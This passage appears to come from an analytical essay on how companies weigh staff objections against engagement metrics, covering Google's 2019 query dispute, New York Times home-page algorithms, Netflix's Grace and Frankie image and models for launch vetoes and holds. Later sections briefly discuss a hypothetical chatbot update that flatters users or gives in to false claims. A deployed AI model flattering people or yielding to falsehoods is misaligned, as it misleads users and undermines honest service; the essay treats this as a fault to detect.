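In March 2026, the Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable and awarded $6 million. Jurors didn't find Zuckerberg credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. Meta has appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The verdict doesn't settle whether the filters were harmful, because the case was about much more than filters, and Google, which doesn't run Instagram, lost too.

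### Google's argument over counting queries

On February 5, 2019, two Google executives declared a "code yellow", the company's term for an urgent problem, because search revenue was likely to finish the quarter well below forecast. Jerry Dischler, who worked on ads, announced the emergency in an email that listed several causes, including slow growth in search queries. Google earns money from ads beside the results, so more queries generally mean more revenue. Dischler asked the search and Chrome teams to find out what was wrong.

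Ben Gomes, the head of search, was already arguing with colleagues about a goal of increasing commercial queries by 2% that year. The Justice Department later published their email thread, "Getting ridiculous", as an exhibit in its antitrust case against Google. In it, Gomes, Fox and Shashi Thakur, an engineering leader, discuss why a better search engine might get fewer queries. Thakur compared search to a mall, where each store is a task, each product a shopper examines is a query, and each purchase is a click on an ad. If the stores become more efficient, people examine fewer products on each visit, though they may visit the mall more often. Bing's managers had come to a similar view of extra searching.

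Nick Fox, the head of product for search, was more sympathetic to the ads team. He didn't see why search shouldn't also make reasonable changes that increased queries, provided they looked good on other metrics. But he thought the search team's usual approach was right, and noted that the ads team's methods had produced strong revenue growth but also "2.5 screens of ads" on phones.

Gomes wrote that search was "getting too close to the money" and that he was worried "growth is all we are thinking about". He was willing to investigate lost queries but not lost revenue. He also wrote that he could be persuaded either way, so he was less defiant than some later accounts suggest. A colleague eventually had the growth target removed from the companywide goals, though she did so because she was afraid that it would leak and that investors would come to expect it.

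The code yellow ended after seven weeks, when the ads team had met its targets. But Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of ads, told Gomes that queries were still weak and that the annual plan would need "drastic steps on the query side". In an angry draft reply, Gomes wrote that Google could easily get more queries in the short term by making search worse, for example by turning off spelling correction. He also warned that counting queries would have a "subtly bad effect as a launch metric" even if everyone agreed not to do anything so crude.

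Gomes testified about the draft in October 2023 (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). He said he had written it in a moment of annoyance and didn't believe he had ever sent it. He also said that Google would never have turned off spelling correction and that the ads team, too, wanted to keep users for the long run. He was testifying for his employer, which had good reason to play down the quarrel. But he still objected to the metric, telling the court that he had never liked queries as a measure of growth.

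He and Raghavan eventually agreed on a different metric, "semantic user needs", which groups related queries together. If someone searches for "costume" and then "Halloween costume", that counts as two queries but one need, so a change that gets the person to the right costume on the first try doesn't lower the metric.

Gomes and Raghavan had equal rank at the time, and both reported to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023). Neither could overrule the other, which must have helped Gomes. A little over a year after Gomes wrote the draft, Raghavan replaced him as head of search. The exhibits don't establish that the dispute was the reason.

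### A better Chrome feature that cost queries

Pressure to increase queries continued after Google dropped them as a metric for search. In late April 2019, the ads team was discussing with Chrome whether to undo a change to the browser's address bar that had been live for seven months. Everyone agreed that undoing the change would be worse for users, but the change had reduced queries, as Google had expected when all the teams involved, including ads, approved it.

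Anil Sabharwal, who led the Chrome team, asked to hold off on the rollback. His staff had quickly found other features that increased queries, and he worried that a rollback would demoralize them. Some users given the old version in an experiment had already reported it on Reddit as a bug. In a reply that later became a court exhibit, Dischler wrote that Google was short of queries and revenue, and that another missed quarter would hurt the share price and the sales staff. He asked whether it was "worth reconsidering a rollback", though he didn't want people to think the reason was that "the Ads team needs revenue".

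The group put off the decision for about two weeks, and the emails end before it was made. Sabharwal had already conceded in writing that, knowing what they now knew, his team probably wouldn't have launched the change until it had other launches to balance the lost queries. From then on, the team might delay a Chrome feature that was better for users until it had another that was better for ads.

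In 2024, the writer Ed Zitron argued that pressure from the ads side had made Google's search worse, and suggested that a March 2019 update had undone earlier improvements. Google called this "baseless speculation" and said that its ads systems don't affect the "organic" (unpaid) results, Search Engine Roundtable reported. The exhibits don't prove Zitron's claim about the update. But Dischler also wrote in his email that the search team was helping to speed up a new mobile layout that would be "very revenue positive". Google's denial covers only the results themselves, so revenue could still affect what the page looks like and when a change ships.

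### Did it help to turn an objection into a number?

| Decision | Effect on usage | Evidence behind the objection | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep News Feed, 2006 | Engagement doubled | Mass protests | Presumably Zuckerberg | Kept, with privacy controls |
| Demote posts "bad for the world", 2020 | Sessions fell | User surveys and a model trained on them | Not public | Weaker version launched |
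| Reduce the boost for reshares, 2020 | Possible loss of MSI | Tests showing less false content | Zuckerberg | Limited mainly to civic and health posts |
| Allow surgery filters, 2019–20 | Not public | Advice from experts and staff | Zuckerberg | Allowed but not recommended |
| Judge search by queries, 2019 | Queries behind forecast | Gomes's judgment | Gomes and Raghavan | New metric |
| Undo the Chrome change, 2019 | Queries would rise | Shared view that users would be worse off | Not public | Postponed |

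Only two of these disputes, both at Facebook, clearly involved a conflict between metrics. In both, the staff who objected got some of the changes they wanted, but not those that would have reduced usage. The objectors to Instagram's filters also got a partial concession, without a metric to support their case. Six cases that became public through leaks and lawsuits can't establish how often metrics help objectors, especially since the objections that are easiest to measure may also be the easiest to satisfy.

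The measurements did help, because Facebook's staff could look for a version that didn't lower visitor numbers only once they had a model that predicted which posts users would call bad. But when both sides have a metric, someone has to decide how much of one to trade for the other. Nobody at Facebook seems to have decided how many sessions the company would give up to remove a given number of bad posts. Without that decision, a company tends to give up none, because it already has a target for sessions.

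Gomes did better by disputing the metric itself. He argued that queries could fall because search had improved, which the ads team could accept without caring less about growth. The argument was good, but Gomes was also the head of search, and an engineer who made the same argument might have been told to hit the target.

Facebook created its meaningful social interactions (MSI) score in response to one objection, but the score later made other objections harder to act on. Zuckerberg worried that people were passively watching videos that did them no good, so his staff designed a score that gave points for comments and reshares, and managers had to protect it. By 2020, someone who thought the feed was making people angrier had to show that fixing it wouldn't reduce "meaningful" interactions, which included angry comments.

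## Editors and designers against metrics in newsrooms, streaming and product design

Ben Gomes could challenge how Google measured growth because he ran its search engine. A newspaper editor has even stronger grounds to challenge metrics, since most people accept that editors choose what goes on the front page. Television executives and designers also argue that some decisions belong to their profession, though Google's designers had little success with that argument.

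Some companies reserve certain decisions for editors or designers. Others let a test or an algorithm choose, but only among options that an editor has approved. Without such a rule, people negotiate each case, and the outcome depends on who argues best or ranks highest.

### Who could see the traffic numbers

From 2011 to 2015, the sociologist Caitlin Petre studied how journalists dealt with traffic figures. She wrote in the Columbia Journalism Review that she interviewed and observed people at the New York Times, the online publisher Gawker Media and Chartbeat, which makes software that shows editors their traffic in real time.

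In *The Traffic Factories*, a report published by Columbia University's Tow Center, Petre (2015) describes metrics as less central at the New York Times than at Gawker. The Times restricted access to the numbers. Petre also describes managers who shared selected figures with their staff as a way to manage them, and a "black market for data".

If a newsroom restricts access to traffic data, a reporter who doesn't know that her story on the city budget got a tenth as many readers as a restaurant review won't feel pressure to write about restaurants. But managers who can see the data can mention it when it supports what they already wanted and keep quiet when it doesn't, and she has no way to check.

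Gawker was at the other extreme, a place where "the numbers dictate editorial value", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Yet one of its editors, A.J. Daulerio, tried limiting the pursuit of traffic to certain writers on certain days. Most organizations that set aside part of their work do so for editors' judgment, but Daulerio set aside part for pursuing traffic. The assigned writer could post anything likely to "make the little Chartbeat meter freak out", except photo galleries, pornography and racist posts. Nieman Lab reports that Daulerio's suggestions included dancing cat videos and fights in Burger King bathrooms. The arrangement presumably let the other writers worry a little less about traffic.

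Chartbeat had to sell numbers to people who distrusted them. It deliberately deferred to journalistic judgment and sheltered its clients from bad news, so editors were resisting figures that it already presented fairly tactfully. The figures still strongly affected morale. Petre found that metrics made journalists excited, anxious, competitive and demoralized, and she advises managers to consider the effects on their staff as well as on the articles.

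Another sociologist, Angèle Christin, spent four years studying web newsrooms in the United States and France and interviewed more than 100 journalists for *Metrics at Work* (2020). An abstract of her research, titled *Living in the Market*, compares a news site in New York with one in Paris. In New York, editors based significant decisions on metrics, but staff journalists were relatively unconcerned about them. In Paris, editors were conflicted about metrics, and staff writers fixated on them.

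Journalists can worry more about traffic where their editors rely on it less. Perhaps the New York writers could ignore the numbers because they knew their editors were responsible for them, while the Paris writers had to guess how much traffic counted. This explanation is speculative and based on only two newsrooms. Christin (2014) concluded that no single strategy for handling metrics suits every publication.

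The Times has since changed its approach and built a dashboard called Stela, which Nieman Lab described as an attempt to make audience data easy to find and "even fun to use". Times editors now protect their judgment mostly by controlling what the algorithms may show.

### How the Times divides its home page

In 2013, The Onion satirized news sites that let clicks choose their top stories. Petre recounts in *Data-Driven Editorial?* that it published a fake op-ed by CNN's digital editor, who explained that a Miley Cyrus performance was that morning's top story because CNN wanted people to click on it.

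The New York Times publishes more than 250 stories a day and has room for 50 to 60 on its home page. Editors used to place every story there by hand. By October 2024, algorithms were helping to fill nearly half of the page, according to Zhen Yang, a data scientist at the paper, in Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024).

Editors keep control of the most important news. The New York Times' *Personalization*, a help page from 2023, promises "a shared news judgment" about such news and says that the paper never personalizes the text of an article. Neither account lists positions that are closed to algorithms, and some algorithmic modules appear in prominent places, including one at the top right. During major news events, editors can also place algorithmic modules near the top to show additional coverage. The boundary therefore seems to depend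 more on a story's importance than on its position.

In slides presented in 2019 and hosted by Data Council, a Times team explained why the paper had been slow to personalize the page. The team thought judgment and curation were central to what the Times offered, and it worried about creating a filter bubble, in which readers see only what already interests them. It also listed "perfectionism" as a reason for the delay.

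In the algorithmic modules, editors first decide which stories are eligible, either by picking them or by setting rules. In 2019, they chose about 30 articles a day for the Editors' Picks section, and the algorithm learned which ones people in different places were likely to click on, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The journalistic newsfeed* (2019). Another module, "In Case You Missed It", shows stories from a pool that editors choose, excluding any the reader has read in the past 30 days, according to Digiday's *How publishers are experimenting with more homepage personalization sections*.

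The algorithm then ranks the eligible stories. The Times often uses a *contextual bandit*, which tries stories on readers and learns to favor the ones that do well, taking account of factors such as location and reading history. Editors can also rank the stories by importance, and the Times can combine the two rankings.

Editors can also change the result by pinning a story to the top, where everyone sees it until an editor unpins it. They found this too blunt, so the data team built a "boost" that starts a story at the top and moves it down at a speed the editors choose. Editors also worried that less popular stories would hardly appear, so each story in the top-right module now gets a minimum number of views before the algorithm takes over.

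Yang acknowledges that higher minimums can reduce engagement. As an invented example, suppose a module gets 10 million views a day, and the minimums give 1 million of them to stories the algorithm would otherwise have dropped. If readers click on those stories 2% of the time and on the algorithm's choices 3% of the time, the guarantee reduces clicks by 10,000 a day, or about 3% of the total. The real loss would probably be smaller, because a bandit has to show new stories to some readers anyway to learn how often people click on them. At the Times, editors and data scientists use A/B tests to set the minimum together, so the editors know roughly how much engagement they lose by guaranteeing views.

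The algorithm hid articles that journalists at the Times had already read, so they couldn't tell whether their own stories were on the home page, and this held the project back. The data team helped to build a browser extension that shows editors every eligible story and each version under test. Without it, editors could have objected to the algorithm in principle but would have had trouble catching its mistakes.

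The Times made the algorithm permanent in that module in spring 2024, about three years after forming a joint team of editors and engineers. The arrangement protected the editors' standards, and they now make a third fewer daily updates to the module. Overall engagement also rose.

Editors may approve two stories separately but object to seeing them together. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), a study based on interviews with news recommendation engineers, describes a recommender that immediately linked a report on arson attacks at a synagogue in New York to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day. The editors told the engineers that this might be inappropriate, though both articles may have been perfectly good. Editors had a central role at every organization in the study except the news aggregators, and they helped write rules for such cases, but somebody usually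 has to see a bad pairing before anyone thinks of a rule against it. Another rule gives weather stories an expiry date.

### What readers lose when editors choose everything

*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long A/B test at the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten, in which a personalized algorithm determined 20% of each article's ranking score. Readers given the personalized ranking clicked on more of the articles they saw, scrolled less to find them and spent longer reading them than readers given the unpersonalized one.

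Editors still have a lot of control when a reader's interest gets a weight of 20%. Suppose the newspaper scores each article from 0 to 1 for general importance and for a reader's interest, then adds 80% of the first score to 20% of the second. Even if the reader loves one article and has no interest in another, the first can overtake the second only if it is less than 0.25 behind on importance. A celebrity story with an importance of 0.3 could never pass a war report at 0.9.

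More surprisingly, readers also read a wider variety of articles and concentrated less on the most popular ones. Editors often oppose personalization because they want people to read widely, but here the old ranking led to narrower reading as well as fewer clicks. Three of the six researchers work for Schibsted, Aftenposten's publisher, which had an interest in the experiment succeeding. The experiment also tested only one level of personalization, so it doesn't show what would happen at 50%.

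Holzleitner and colleagues review earlier tests which suggest that editorial control loses fewer clicks than it seems to. In 2010, Google News tried a new algorithm that increased clicks on recommended stories by 30%, but clicks on the site as a whole didn't increase because the recommendations had drawn readers from other parts of the page. People did visit 14% more often, so the change may still have been worthwhile. A newspaper that measures only the part of the page its algorithm controls could easily overestimate how many clicks it loses when editors choose the stories.

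Restricting a recommendation algorithm to good articles can be profitable. Researchers working with a popular Japanese news app found that low-quality articles often attracted many clicks, but people were less likely to finish them. With experts' help, the researchers sorted articles by quality and recommended only high-quality ones to one group of readers. Click-through rates and sales both rose, so the advertisers' own measure would have supported the app's editors if they had objected to the bad articles.

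### Headlines that editors are willing to print

The New York Times began a serious program of headline tests in April 2016 with a team of two. Ten months later, a senior editor, Mark Bulik, was in charge of it, according to Digiday's *The New York Times is experimenting with mobile-specific headlines*. For an article about airlines abandoning in-flight entertainment systems because passengers had their own devices, a headline addressed to people reading on a phone helped get 26% more clicks on mobile.

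*How the New York Times A/B tests their headlines* (2021) quotes the newspaper's description of a typical test, in which half of readers see one headline on the home page and half see another for about half an hour. An undated New York Times job advertisement lists keeping such text in the newspaper's style as a duty of home page editors, and another lists reviewing the quality and tone of what it publishes.

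Readers therefore choose between two headlines that an editor would be willing to print. A misleading headline might get more clicks than either, but it shouldn't get into the test. The paper gives up any extra clicks it would have brought, and somebody has to write a second good headline, often while the news is still breaking.

This protection can weaken. An editor who watches hundreds of tests will learn which kinds of headlines win and may start writing more of them. Each one could be accurate and within the rules, while the headlines as a whole become more like the clickbait she meant to keep out. A half-hour test can't detect this change because it compares two headlines on one day.

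Acme could use the same arrangement for its greetings. The policy specialist would rule out "I missed you" and any other greeting that claims feelings, and the product team would test the rest. The team might lose its most effective greeting, but the specialist would no longer have to find a metric that the greeting makes worse.

### The Netflix image without Jane Fonda

At Netflix, executives decide what to make. The company's chief content officer, Bela Bajaria, told a conference that algorithms help people discover shows but don't determine which ones it creates (Fortune, 2023). Another executive, Ted Sarandos, once described the decisions as "70 percent gut and 30 percent data".

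Netflix relies much more on data to persuade subscribers to watch what it already has. In 2016, executives valued the recommendation system at $1 billion a year in retained customers, according to Quartz. But a promotional image both recommends a title and publicizes its stars, so the technology staff and the Hollywood staff each had grounds for wanting to choose it.

Netflix's product and content teams came into conflict over the comedy *Grace and Frankie*, starring Jane Fonda and Lily Tomlin. After the second season came out in 2016, the product team promoted it in the US with an image that showed only Tomlin, because more people had clicked in tests when Fonda wasn't in the picture. The content team in Los Angeles feared that this would alienate Fonda and might violate her contract. The technology group in Los Gatos replied that Netflix shouldn't ignore the data. *The Netflix Data War*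 (Peng, 2018) quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of the argument, which ended with Netflix putting images that included Fonda "back in the mix".

The statistician Roger Peng doesn't think the analysis failed. He argues that the data team probably hadn't seen the contract and would have struggled to quantify the value of a long relationship with an actor even with full information. The content team cared about something the test didn't measure, and nothing in the Journal's reporting suggests that the team doubted the test.

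Whether the image broke the contract was a question for a lawyer, and if it did, Netflix had a good reason to withdraw it however many people clicked. Netflix had to use its own judgment about whether Fonda would be offended and whether that would hurt the company more than losing the clicks. The content team knew her much better than the technology group did, but it also had to keep working with her and may have exaggerated the danger. Neither the size of the lost audience nor the name of the person who decided is public.

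Negotiating each case let Netflix consider facts that no general rule would have covered, but it is slow and gets harder as the number of images grows. By 2024 the company was also tailoring summaries and trailers to different viewers, as Liedtke (2024) reported in *Netflix’s ‘secret sauce’ tailors summaries, trailers to fit different tastes*. Senior executives can't argue about every version of every trailer the way they can about one picture of Jane Fonda.

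Some stars have avoided the negotiation by getting contracts with Netflix that give them approval over trailers and even the short video that plays when a viewer hovers over a picture. They can veto this material even though they don't work for the product team and have no duty to increase Netflix's audience. Netflix accepts this because a star who is refused can take her next show to a competitor.

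The case may not be typical. Peng suspects the story reached the press because one side was losing, and guesses that the losing side was the data team. Disputes that the data team won quietly would be less likely to become news.

### Forty-one shades of blue

In a dispute over the color of a Google toolbar, designers objected to a test result, but an executive made the decision. Jamie Divine, a designer, had chosen a blue that his team liked. A product manager then tested a greener shade and found that people were more likely to click. The designers resisted, so Marissa Mayer, the executive in charge, chose a color halfway between the two. *Google and design* quotes a 2009 account that says she then asked the team to test 41 gradations between the competing blues.

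Mayer's compromise was diplomatic, but neither the designers' judgment nor the test result supported it. The test of 41 shades at least gave everyone a procedure to follow, though the designers' preference no longer counted, except perhaps in choosing one end of the range.

Douglas Bowman, Google's first visual designer, left the company in March 2009. In *Goodbye, Google* (Stopdesign, 2009), he mentioned Google's test of 41 shades of blue and a recent debate over whether a border should be three, four or five pixels wide, in which colleagues had asked him to prove his case. He thought Google used data as a crutch, which kept it from making daring design decisions.

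Bowman also objected to designers' lack of authority at Google. The company had operated for seven years without a classically trained designer, and none of its designers held a senior, respected leadership position. Bowman believed that a company without such a designer near the top eventually runs out of reasons for its design decisions and turns to data instead. But he admitted that he couldn't prove Google wrong by pointing to lost money or users.

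A company that earns money from clicks has reason to test colors, because tiny differences can be worth a lot. Bing's new text colors proved valuable even though design experts had doubted them. Microsoft had relied for years on expert designers to choose its colors, according to Kohavi and Thomke, so it may have been missing similar gains.

Early complaints can also be misleading. When MSN began opening Hotmail in a new tab for its American users, 20% of the feedback messages on the first day were about the change, and most were negative. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the share fell to 4% in the second week and 2% after that. People may have got used to the tabs or just stopped writing in.

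But Bing's colors were an unusual success. Kohavi and colleagues estimate that perhaps one in 500 experiments at Bing produces such a large, repeatable gain for so little work. If a fraction *π* of ideas are that good, and tests have 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that a significant result is real is

0.8*π* / (0.8*π* + 0.05(1 − *π*)).

If the prior probability *π* that a design change works is 1/500, the probability that it works after one successful test is about 3%. A second independent success at the same threshold would raise that only to about 34%, so designers are right to ask for stronger evidence when someone claims that a new shade of blue is worth millions.

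Testing 41 shades raises the same problem as having several launch metrics. Even if all the shades work equally well, about one will look like an improvement by chance. Google has enough users to apply a correction like Spotify's and still detect a real improvement.

The blog that quoted the story of the blues also defended designers on the grounds that ten years of experience is like having absorbed thousands of test results. That is true of a designer who has learned how her past choices turned out, but Microsoft's experienced designers still underestimated how much effect a color could have.

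Tests are also much better at choosing among small variations than at producing a new design. Irene Au of Google's design team said that data is "most useful for optimising and refining an established concept", according to TechRadar's *The secrets of Google's design team*. Kohavi and colleagues advise companies to make some big bets alongside their small changes. On that view, Google had a better reason to test shades of blue than Bowman allowed, but little reason to make its designers justify every decision with data.

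Google could have left borders to its designers and tested only the colors of things people click on. It would occasionally have missed a slightly better border, but Bowman would have had more time for the larger design problems he wanted to work on.

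## Ways to design a veto, and what each costs

Anyone who can stop launches will sometimes stop a good one. If Acme gives its testers a veto, they will block some good updates along with the faulty ones. Acme can estimate how many of each before it chooses a rule.

### How many people should have to agree

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) models organizations whose members sometimes reject good projects and sometimes accept bad ones. It compares hierarchies, in which a project needs everyone's approval, with polyarchies, in which any one person can approve it.

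Suppose Acme has two reviewers who work independently, and each approves 90% of sound updates and 30% of faulty ones. If both must approve, each has a veto, and 81% of sound updates (0.9 × 0.9) and 9% of faulty ones (0.3 × 0.3) get through. If either approval is enough, 99% of sound updates and 51% of faulty ones get through.

The better rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates are faulty. The last two columns below give the total harm from mistakes per 100 updates, counting each sound update that Acme holds back as 1. A faulty launch counts as 9 in one column and only 2 in the other, where Acme can quickly roll it back.

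| Who must approve | Sound updates approved | Faulty updates approved | Cost if a faulty launch costs 9 | Cost if it costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 100% | 45.0 | 10.0 |
| Either of two reviewers | 99% | 51% | 23.9 | 6.1 |
| A single reviewer | 90% | 30% | 23.0 | 12.5 |
| Both of two reviewers | 81% | 9% | 22.1 | 19.0 |
| Any two of three reviewers | 97% | 22% | 12.4 | 4.8 |

Two vetoes do slightly better than one when faulty launches are expensive. When faulty launches are cheap, two vetoes cost Acme nearly twice as much as no review, because the reviewers hold back so many sound updates.

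A majority of three does best in both columns, since one person's mistake no longer decides the outcome, but Acme has to pay for a third reviewer. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes this added expense as typical of arrangements between the two extremes. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz studied how large a committee should be, and how much agreement it should require, when evaluation takes effort.

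These numbers assume that all the reviewers are looking for the same faults, so they don't count against every veto. If Acme's head of child safety is the only one who can recognize a certain danger, it would be silly to let two colleagues outvote her on it. A veto makes more sense for a specialist like her than for people with similar skills, such as Acme's six testers, who would do better to vote.

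The numbers also assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently. Two testers who learned the job from the same manager will probably miss some of the same things. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), which models organizations of people and AI agents, gives a simple way to represent this. With probability *ρ*, the agents share a single judgment, right or wrong, and otherwise they judge independently. If Acme's two reviewers behaved like this and both had to approve, the share of faulty updates that got through would be

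0.3*ρ* + 0.09(1 − *ρ*).

At *ρ* = 0.5, that is 19.5%, so the second reviewer achieves only half of what she would if she were independent. She also wrongly blocks half as many additional sound updates, but Acme still pays her full salary. (The paper treats people's errors as independent and applies the shared judgment only to AI agents, which seems generous to people.)

The result is worse if the two reviewers miss many of the same faults but object to different sound updates. If *ρ* is 0.5 for faulty updates and zero for sound ones, the cost of two vetoes rises from 22.1 to 26.8, more than the cost of a single reviewer. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) studies this kind of asymmetry between good and bad proposals. Acme should therefore choose a second reviewer who notices different faults, even if she is a little less accurate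 than the best available reviewer who resembles the first.

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) proposes designing any kind of review by modeling the reviewers' errors and shared biases, then calculating the results of an arrangement before setting it up. This is sensible, but most companies would have to guess the error rates.

### When a flag should stop a launch

A tester's flag raises the probability that an update is faulty, and Acme has to decide whether it raises it enough. Let *p* be that probability, *L* the loss from launching a faulty update and *D* the cost of delaying a sound one. If Acme launches, its expected loss is *pL*. If it holds the update back and the hold uncovers any fault, its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*D*. Acme should hold when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, which means when

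*p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*).

Suppose again that 5% of updates are faulty, and that testers flag 60% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 updates, they will flag 30 that are faulty and 95 that are sound. The chance that a flagged update is faulty is therefore 30/125, or 24%.

About 25% of flags are correct. If *D* is 1 and *L* is 9, the threshold is 10%, so Acme should hold every update that its testers flag. If quick rollback cuts *L* to 2, the threshold rises to 33%, and Acme should launch despite a flag. By this rule, OpenAI's decision to launch HH over its testers' doubts was defensible if such doubts were usually false alarms or a rollback would prevent most of the harm.

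An objection is weaker evidence of a problem when testers often object to sound updates. If Acme's testers flagged 30% of sound updates instead of 10%, a flag would raise *p* to only 9.5%, and Acme should launch even when *L* is 9.

A hold also protects nobody if no one investigates during the delay. If Acme has only a probability *c* of finding a real fault in that time, the threshold becomes *D*/(*D* + *cL*). With *L* at 9 and *p* at 24%, holding is worthwhile only if *c* is above about 35%.

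Companies usually have some idea of *D*, because they can estimate the revenue or users they would lose by waiting. Without a record of past objections, they rarely know how many updates are faulty or how often testers are right. *L* is even harder to estimate, especially when the company doesn't measure the harm, so a product manager who wants to launch can always pick a low number.

Even without precise numbers, the formula shows what someone has to believe to launch. With *p* at 24%, Acme should hold if it thinks a faulty launch would cost more than about three times as much as the delay. People can argue about that ratio more productively than about whether the tester's feeling is "real evidence".

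### A veto that nobody can override

If nobody can override Acme's head of child safety, the product team can't appeal her decision or wait for a more sympathetic boss. This arrangement suits harms that a rollback can't undo, where *L* is so large that even a slight suspicion should stop a launch.

When no one can overrule a specialist's veto, her mistaken refusals also stand, and each added veto can block more sound updates. If five specialists each have a veto, and each independently refuses 10% of sound updates, only 59% of sound updates will get past all of them.

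Her incentives may also be bad. People will blame her for a harmful launch, but hardly anyone will blame her for delaying a good product by six months, so she may refuse far more often than the threshold justifies. Or she may hardly ever refuse, because each refusal makes enemies and the chief executive can replace her. Fixed terms and a separate budget would make her less afraid to refuse, but they wouldn't stop her from refusing too often.

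A company can limit overuse of a veto by confining it to a few subjects. People will then argue about what those subjects include, as they might about the "safety and security" powers of OpenAI's committee.

### A short hold and a test

Acme could give a weaker power to more people. Any of its six testers could delay an update for one week, and the launch would then go ahead unless someone senior extended the hold. If the harm from a month's delay is 1, the harm from a week's delay is about 0.25, and the threshold falls to 11% even when *L* is only 2. So the flag that didn't justify a month's delay does justify a week's, provided a week is long enough to find the fault.

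The product team could simply wait for the week to end, so Acme has to assign someone to investigate and should decide at the start what result would extend the hold. It could also limit each tester to three holds per year, which would discourage frivolous ones. But a tester who had used all three by October couldn't hold a bad update in November.

The week is usually best spent checking the tester's impression, for example by counting how often the old and new versions give in to a user who insists on something false. If the true rate has risen from 20% to 30%, about 290 prompts per version give an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level.

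A test like this can let Acme decide without agreeing on *L*. Suppose it catches 80% of real faults and wrongly fails 5% of sound updates. If a flagged update fails the test, the chance that it is faulty rises from 24% to 83%. If it passes, the chance drops to 6%. Acme should hold an update that fails and launch one that passes, whether *L* is 9 or 2.

Some objections will be lost when they are turned into tests. The chatbot may flatter people only after an hour of conversation, which short prompts would miss. The policy specialist's objection to "I missed you" can't be expressed as a failing score. And once a company is used to testing flags, managers may start to dismiss any worry that arrives without a test. The tester would then have no more influence than before, and she would have the extra work of producing tests.

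### Limited rollouts

Releasing an update to 5% of users delays it almost as much as a hold does, since the other 95% still have to wait. Unlike a hold, it gives Acme evidence from real use, but it also exposes 5% of users to whatever the tester was worried about.

That evidence helps only if Acme looks for the suspected fault. If it watches only the return rate and the thumbs-up rate, a flattering chatbot will do as well with 5% of users as it did in the A/B test. A limited rollout, like a small A/B test, can also miss rare harms.

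A company can match the response to the possible damage, as Kuaishou's AgentX does with its tiers of guardrails. Acme might keep its few absolute vetoes for severe and irreversible harms, and use holds and limited rollouts for the rest. But Acme would have to classify each harm before it knew much about it, and the product team would have a strong incentive to call the harm moderate.

### Written reasons and escalation

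Acme could instead leave the decision with the head of product but require him to write down why he is overriding a tester. This takes him perhaps an hour.

A useful explanation includes a prediction that someone can check, such as "complaints about flattery won't rise by more than 10% in the first month". If Acme kept these predictions, it would gradually build the record of good and bad flags that it needs to estimate *p*. But it is much easier to write that he carefully considered all points of view. Lawyers may even prefer that, since frank explanations can end up as court exhibits, as Google's emails did.

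If Acme relies on escalation, the dispute should go to a person whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch. She will know less about the update than either side, so she needs time and preferably her own staff. Otherwise she will tend to believe the better-prepared side, which is usually the team that has worked on the product for months. Such a person is also hard to find near the top of a company, because the chief executive has the biggest launch target.

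American government agencies have tried various formal channels for dissent. *Stifling Dissent*, from the Project On Government Oversight, distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from channels that require an investigation and a conclusion. Agencies with the stronger kind mostly use it for technical disputes. The group found few public cases in which any of these channels had changed a policy or led officials to seriously reconsider one. Successful dissents may attract less publicity than failed ones, but the finding is still discouraging for anyone who hopes that a way to submit objections will be enough.

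### NASA's safety staff and the shuttle disasters

NASA lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, along with both crews. After Challenger, a commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA created the office within months but didn't give its head direct authority. Safety staff still depended on other programs for funding. Government auditors criticized this in 1990, but NASA still didn't centralize the money.

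The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. NASA told the investigation board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", so everyone nominally had a veto. But the board found that safety staff had been silent about foam. It had hit shuttles for years, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance issue.

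The board blamed money and information more than a lack of courage. The shuttle program "bought" its safety services, so it paid the people who were supposed to check it. One manager held safety roles for the program, the space center and headquarters at the same time, and in effect had to independently assess his own work. Safety staff couldn't do detailed analyses themselves, so if they objected in a meeting, the other side almost always knew more.

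In 2002, a task force had suggested giving an independent safety group one of three "keys" needed for each launch, with NASA and its contractor holding the others. The board thought this solution was imperfect but agreed that an independent group should be able to halt launch preparations. It wanted technical experts, rather than program managers, to control the safety requirements and decide when to waive them.

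The US Navy's nuclear reactor program separates technical authority and funding from the managers responsible for costs and schedules. It also requires management to examine a proposal critically itself if nobody offers a minority opinion, a rule that would cost Acme almost nothing to copy.

The board also had some data supporting independence. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit free of schedule and cost pressures, checks Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, versus 14.6% for commercial ones. The comparison is rough, since the Air Force may have bought better rockets. The board also warned against adding layers of protection indefinitely, because each one complicates the organization and can cause new failures.

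NASA now has "Technical Authorities" for engineering, safety and health. According to its governance handbook (NASA, 2020), they are funded separately from the programs they oversee. Under older guidance in NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, they have a veto that can be appealed: their decisions about their own requirements bind a program, but the program can ask for a review at a higher level.

The handbook also lets an individual file a "Formal Dissent". She and the people she disagrees with first write down the facts they agree on, then each side's position and reasons. They present these together to the next level of management. If she is dissatisfied, she can appeal as far up as NASA's administrator. Anyone who rejects the dissent must explain why to her and to the managers above.

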